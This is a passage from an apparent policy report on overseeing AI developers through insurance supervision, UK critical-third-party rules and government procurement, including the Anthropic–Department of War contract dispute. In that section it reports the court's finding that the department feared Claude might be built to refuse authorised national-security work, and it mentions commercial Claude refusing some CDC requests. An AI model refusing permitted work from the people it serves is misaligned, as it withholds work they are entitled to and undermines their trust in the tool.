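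This objection is strong against making insurers responsible for the model itself, but much weaker against making them responsible for how they use it. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics to insurers, told the commissioners that an insurer can use the same product lawfully or unlawfully. The supplier may not know which pricing plan its score goes into. It would be fair for the developer to answer for what it alone knows, such as its tests, the faults it has found and the changes it has made, and for the insurer to answer for its decisions about customers.

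Standard contract terms could move some of the burden in that direction. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lists terms that financial firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. For important functions, these include the right of the firm and its regulator to inspect the supplier. A small insurer with such a list wouldn't have to work out what to ask for or pay a lawyer to draft it. But the insurer would still have to enforce the contract if the developer broke it, and might not want to sue a company whose model it uses every day.

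#### The commissioners' plan for suppliers

The commissioners are also trying to get information directly from suppliers. Their first draft, in December 2025, would have required suppliers to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). That draft covered all lines of insurance. After receiving 23 comment letters, most of them in favor of a more risk-based approach, the commissioners published a narrower draft in July 2026. NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) would make registration voluntary and cover only the models and data that insurers use to price and underwrite property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. Claims, marketing and fraud detection may follow in later phases.

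A supplier would register once, with the NAIC, and describe its models and its controls over them. It would have to answer regulators' questions by a deadline and report material changes. Every year, one of its senior leaders would certify that its products comply with insurance law in each state where insurers use them. In the Milwaukee example, a registered supplier would probably have reported the switch to a new model before the examiner noticed the rejections. It could also have shown her technical details that it didn't want the insurer to see.

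Registration is voluntary, but if a supplier withholds information that a regulator has requested, the regulator may forbid insurers in the state to use its product. Erica Eversman, of a consumer education group on car repairs and insurance, asked why the commissioners didn't make registration compulsory if it was so useful. McKenney defended the voluntary version on the grounds that the alternatives seemed to need new laws, which might differ from state to state.

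Suppliers also objected. Rehor said that no officer of a supplier could certify compliance in every state, because insurers control how they use the product. He also wanted written notice and time to fix a problem before a ban. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, replied that regulators want vendors to sign off on what they have built because regulators have far fewer staff than insurers and vendors. Rehor has the better argument about insurers' conduct, but Chou's point justifies a narrower certificate covering the supplier's own tests and disclosures.

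A general-purpose model probably wouldn't count as an underwriting model under the plan, which defines an underwriting model as one designed to guide an insurer's decisions on whom to cover. The software supplier in the Milwaukee example would be the one to register. The frontier developer might still count as a data supplier, because the plan's definition of underwriting data includes the output of other companies' models. But the developer could decline to register, and Wisconsin could then, again, only restrict what the insurer may use.

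#### Direct oversight in Britain

In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party" (HM Treasury, 2024). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then directly make rules for that supplier, demand information from it and investigate it. American bank regulators have long had a similar power to examine banks' service providers. State insurance commissioners generally don't, and Rhode Island's insurance regulator, Elizabeth Dwyer, mentioned the lack of authority at a meeting on privacy rules in August.

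The first four British designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies must report incidents to regulators and affected firms, and test how they would cope with disruption. Regulators can also require reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). Banks that use these suppliers keep all their existing duties.

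Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee had called in January for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The EU has designated 19 suppliers under its equivalent law.

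Google and Microsoft also develop AI, and many firms use frontier models through cloud platforms. If one of those platforms failed and banks lost the AI that checks payments for fraud, the regulators could question the cloud company directly. The regime is meant to protect financial stability, so it suits outages much better than bad answers from a model. A model that gave thousands of borrowers poor mortgage advice might never disrupt the financial system, and the FCA would have to deal with the bad advice through the banks that used the model.

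### The gap the Mills Review found

A week before the designations took effect, the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), in which executive director Sheldon Mills examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030. As *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) explains, the review concludes that supervision can't remain firm-by-firm because so many firms share the same AI suppliers. For example, a hundred lenders could each test the same model and find its error rate tolerable, even though the error affected the same kind of borrower at every lender. An examiner who visited the lenders one at a time might never see that these borrowers couldn't avoid the error by going to another lender.

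Mills recommended that British regulators consider whether they need greater powers to deal with harms of this kind, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review*. He also urged the FCA to look within three to six months, or by early January 2027, at AI services outside its remit. He didn't call for wholesale new regulation of AI. The existing duties of senior managers and the duty to treat consumers well would not change, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

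When someone asks ChatGPT about their pension, the FCA has no licensed firm on which to impose conditions. Designating OpenAI as a critical supplier wouldn't help, because that regime covers only the services a company provides to financial firms. The FCA could argue that a personal recommendation from a chatbot already counts as regulated advice, and might have to defend that view in court. Otherwise it would need the Treasury and Parliament to change the law, since they decide which financial activities require a licence.

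## Public purchasing as leverage

Procurement leverage is the influence a public body gains by attaching conditions to what it buys. A state that buys Claude or ChatGPT for its staff, for example, can set conditions for the seller directly instead of relying on an insurer or a bank to pass them on. This often requires no new statute. It is also fairly safe from federal interference so far, because the legislation proposed in the December 2025 executive order would exempt states' own purchases of AI.

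### How a purchasing condition works

Suppose a state's Medicaid agency, which pays for poorer people's health care, wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. In its call for bids, the agency can rule out any product whose maker hasn't tested its dosing advice in both English and Spanish. Bidders then describe their tests on a disclosure form. The contract can require the winner to give thirty days' notice before changing the model and let outside testers check the chatbot's answers while patients are using it. If the seller breaks these terms, the agency can withhold payment or cancel the contract. In serious cases, the state can exclude the seller from future contracts.

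A company can avoid purchasing rules by not bidding. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) explains that these rules put safeguards into contracts instead of imposing legal duties on everyone. They also tend to cover only the product the state buys. A developer could give the Medicaid agency a carefully tested chatbot and leave ChatGPT unchanged for consumers who ask it about ibuprofen. Developers already separate their products this way. Anthropic, for example, sells national security agencies a version called Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the commercial one.

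A state risks losing its freedom as a buyer if it uses a contract to try to control the rest of a seller's business. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was punishing companies for their conduct, which was the federal government's job, rather than trying to get better goods. If Congress preempted state rules on AI models, a developer could make the same argument against a state that boycotted it over its consumer chatbot.

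### San José's coalition of buyers

AI companies hesitated to answer when San José's staff asked about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other governments had the same trouble, so about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on it together. They went public as the GovAI Coalition in March 2024, with templates that any public body can use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an article co-written by a San José employee, considered two of these templates critical for purchasing: a fact sheet on which the vendor gives technical details of its system, and a set of standard contract clauses.

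The templates are most useful to a town that has no engineer and wouldn't know what to ask. Vendors benefit too, because they can fill in one fact sheet and send it to every customer.

The coalition has grown quickly. It has more than 3,000 members at over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). According to a GovAI Coalition presentation, by August 2025 members had written AI policies from the templates and submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. These contracts let other agencies buy on terms that one agency has negotiated, so good terms can spread with little extra negotiation.

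None of these figures shows that a vendor changed its terms. An agency can sign a contract even if the vendor leaves half the fact sheet blank. It would be more informative to know how many signed contracts contain the coalition's clauses unaltered, and whether any of the sellers were frontier developers.

The coalition is also better set up to share documents than to bargain. ArcaMax reports that San José is turning it into a non-profit with a $150,000 grant, and that its board members will serve as individuals, not as representatives of their cities. This arrangement does not commit any city to turn down a vendor that rejects the clauses.

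### California's order and its discount

On 30 March 2026, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications for companies that want to sell AI to California. Vendors would have to attest to and explain their policies. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest", since the recommendations aren't binding until the state writes them into its contracts. According to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order applies to vendors anywhere in the country but doesn't tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

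On 8 July, almost three weeks before the recommendations were due, the state announced an agreement that lets its departments buy Claude at a 50% discount (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026). California therefore seems to have settled the price before the certification. Departments may still be able to add conditions when they order Claude, but the state had more leverage before it signed the agreement.

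### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI purchases that strongly favoured the government. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the draft gave agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the vendor's safety policies.

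The draft also had the same weakness as conditions on insurers. In Baker Botts' example, a 200-person company sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, even though it uses the model on standard terms it can't negotiate.

A revised draft in June dealt with this by giving each company in the supply chain its own clause, including the developer that trains the model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how the main contractor must pass the right clause on to each supplier. In the Milwaukee insurer example, where the software supplier couldn't get an explanation from the developer, a clause like this could have contractually required the developer to help. The contractor would still need the developer to sign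 it, but a developer has much more reason to sign for the whole federal government than for one insurer.

The June draft made substantial concessions in return, limiting the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and not requiring sellers to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", which include being truthful and not favouring "ideological dogmas". In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to those principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

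The GSA issued its final AI acquisition policy for new contracts on 1 October, before formal rulemaking, and incorporated some of the public comments (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Although the federal government buys far more than any state, it softened its terms after sellers complained.

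### Models for a dollar

In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also charged $1, Google charged 47 cents, and in September xAI charged 42 cents.

An agency that pays a developer only a dollar for its product gains no leverage by threatening to withhold payment. But developers presumably offered that price to get federal workers used to their products, so an agency can bargain over access to its workers before it signs.

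An agency's bargaining position weakens once its staff depend on the model. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees takes a $1 offer, and the price in the second year is $300 per employee, or $3 million. Moving to a rival that charges the same would cost $2 million in retraining, new security checks and rebuilt software. The developer could then charge almost $2 million more than the rival, or refuse audit rights that the agency values at less than $2 million, and the agency would still be better off staying. In the first year, the agency could have chosen the rival without paying these switching costs.

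An agency can protect itself by getting written terms on the renewal price, audit rights and help with moving its data before the discounted year begins. While the discounts last, it can also run two or three developers' models side by side for a few dollars, so that its staff know more than one system and can switch more easily.

### The defence department and Anthropic

In the hardest bargaining over an AI contract so far, the buyer wanted fewer limits on the model. In July 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

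Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Defence Department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

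Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Most of that loss would have to come from defence contractors and other customers with links to the department. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation.

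#### How the dispute has turned out

Anthropic sued in two courts, under different statutes, and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. But she called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

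On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the department considered authorised.

The government's supporters have a reasonable concern about dependence on a supplier, because an army can't plan around a tool that might not carry out an order. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military buyer faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. On the evidence before Judge Lin, though, Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The remaining concern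 was that Anthropic might tamper with the next version, but the department tests each version before using it, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. Meanwhile, the Department of War has been replacing Claude. In September it expected to have all its classified AI work on other suppliers' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

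The department got most of what it wanted through ordinary negotiation, and threats that put billions of dollars at risk didn't get it the rest. A state that wants test results from a developer should have a better chance, because those are much easier to give up than a principle the company says it was founded on. If the developer refuses, the state can lawfully switch suppliers. But it should not copy the federal government's methods, because punishing a developer for criticising its policies would expose it to the same First Amendment claim.

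### What a state's business is worth to a developer

A rough calculation suggests that AI vendors can afford to walk away from California, at least in terms of revenue, although the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* claims otherwise.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. California has roughly 250,000 state employees. Suppose a licence costs $30 a month and the state gets half off, as it does on Claude. Licences for every employee would then cost

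250,000 employees × $15 × 12 months = $45 million a year.

Twenty states averaging 100,000 employees each would spend $360 million at the same price. The table compares these amounts with the revenue of a developer the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025.

| Buyer | Yearly spending | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California, with a licence for every state employee | $45 million | 0.2% |
| Twenty states together | $360 million | 1.8% |
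| The defence department, at the maximum in its Anthropic agreement | $100 million | 0.5% |

The estimates for the states are generous, because they assume that every employee gets a licence and that every state picks the same developer. The largest developers' revenue has probably also grown since. But AI agents that do whole tasks can cost much more than a chatbot licence. If the states spent ten times as much and the developer's other customers spent no more than they do now, California's share would rise to about 2% and the twenty states' share to 18%. The other customers would surely spend more too, so the states' shares would rise less than that.

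Even a small share of a developer's revenue can be enough to win a low-cost concession. If half of California's $45 million is profit, a developer gains by accepting any set of conditions that costs it less than $22.5 million a year. Filling in a fact sheet, giving notice of new versions and letting outside testers in would cost a small fraction of that. Retraining a model or holding back a release could easily cost more. Twenty states acting together could ask for changes costing the developer up to $180 million, provided none of them left the hard bargaining to the others.

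A government contract is also worth more to the seller than the revenue it brings in. A developer that sold its product for a dollar clearly expected other benefits. One is reputation, since a hospital may feel safer buying a model that the state has already checked. Another is access to a whole sector. For example, a contract with a state university's hospitals would introduce a model to thousands of young doctors who will later work elsewhere. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a top secret security clearance, presumably because so much other business depended on it. A state could use developers' interest in these benefits as leverage by publishing which products met its conditions and which developers declined to answer.

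### How a medical board could use another agency's contract

A medical board buys almost nothing, so it has to persuade an agency that buys more. That agency will usually want a product that is cheap and useful, and it may even want fewer safeguards than the public gets. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get around the refusals. That was sensible for disease experts, but it shows that a buyer can find a model too cautious.

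In Pennsylvania, the board's doctors could begin by writing a page of conditions for any health chatbot the state buys. Under these conditions, the chatbot must never claim a medical licence, and the seller must keep records of medical conversations and report dangerous errors. The agency that runs Medicaid could then include the page in its next call for bids. Writing the page would take the doctors a few days, whereas the small board's lawsuit in the earlier example cost $400,000. The contract should also name the board as a recipient of the error reports and test results, because otherwise only the agency that signed it could demand them.

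The Medicaid agency might object that the conditions add work and deter bidders. Pennsylvania's governor could settle the matter, since he oversees the agency and appoints most of the board. His administration has been an OpenAI customer since 2024, when it began a trial of ChatGPT for office staff. But a governor more interested in attracting a data centre could just as easily tell the board to drop the idea.

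The arrangement should carry less antitrust risk than a board's own orders, because officials outside the medical profession would decide which conditions to adopt. Those officials should be suspicious if the doctors ask for a rule requiring a physician to approve every answer about a painkiller.

The contract wouldn't cover the woman in Pittsburgh if she kept using ChatGPT. But if the Medicaid chatbot ran on the same model, testing its dosing advice would give the board some evidence about the answers she was getting, without the $500,000 bill that ten boards struggled to split. Before the state signed, the board would have to ask for the right to use those results outside the contract.
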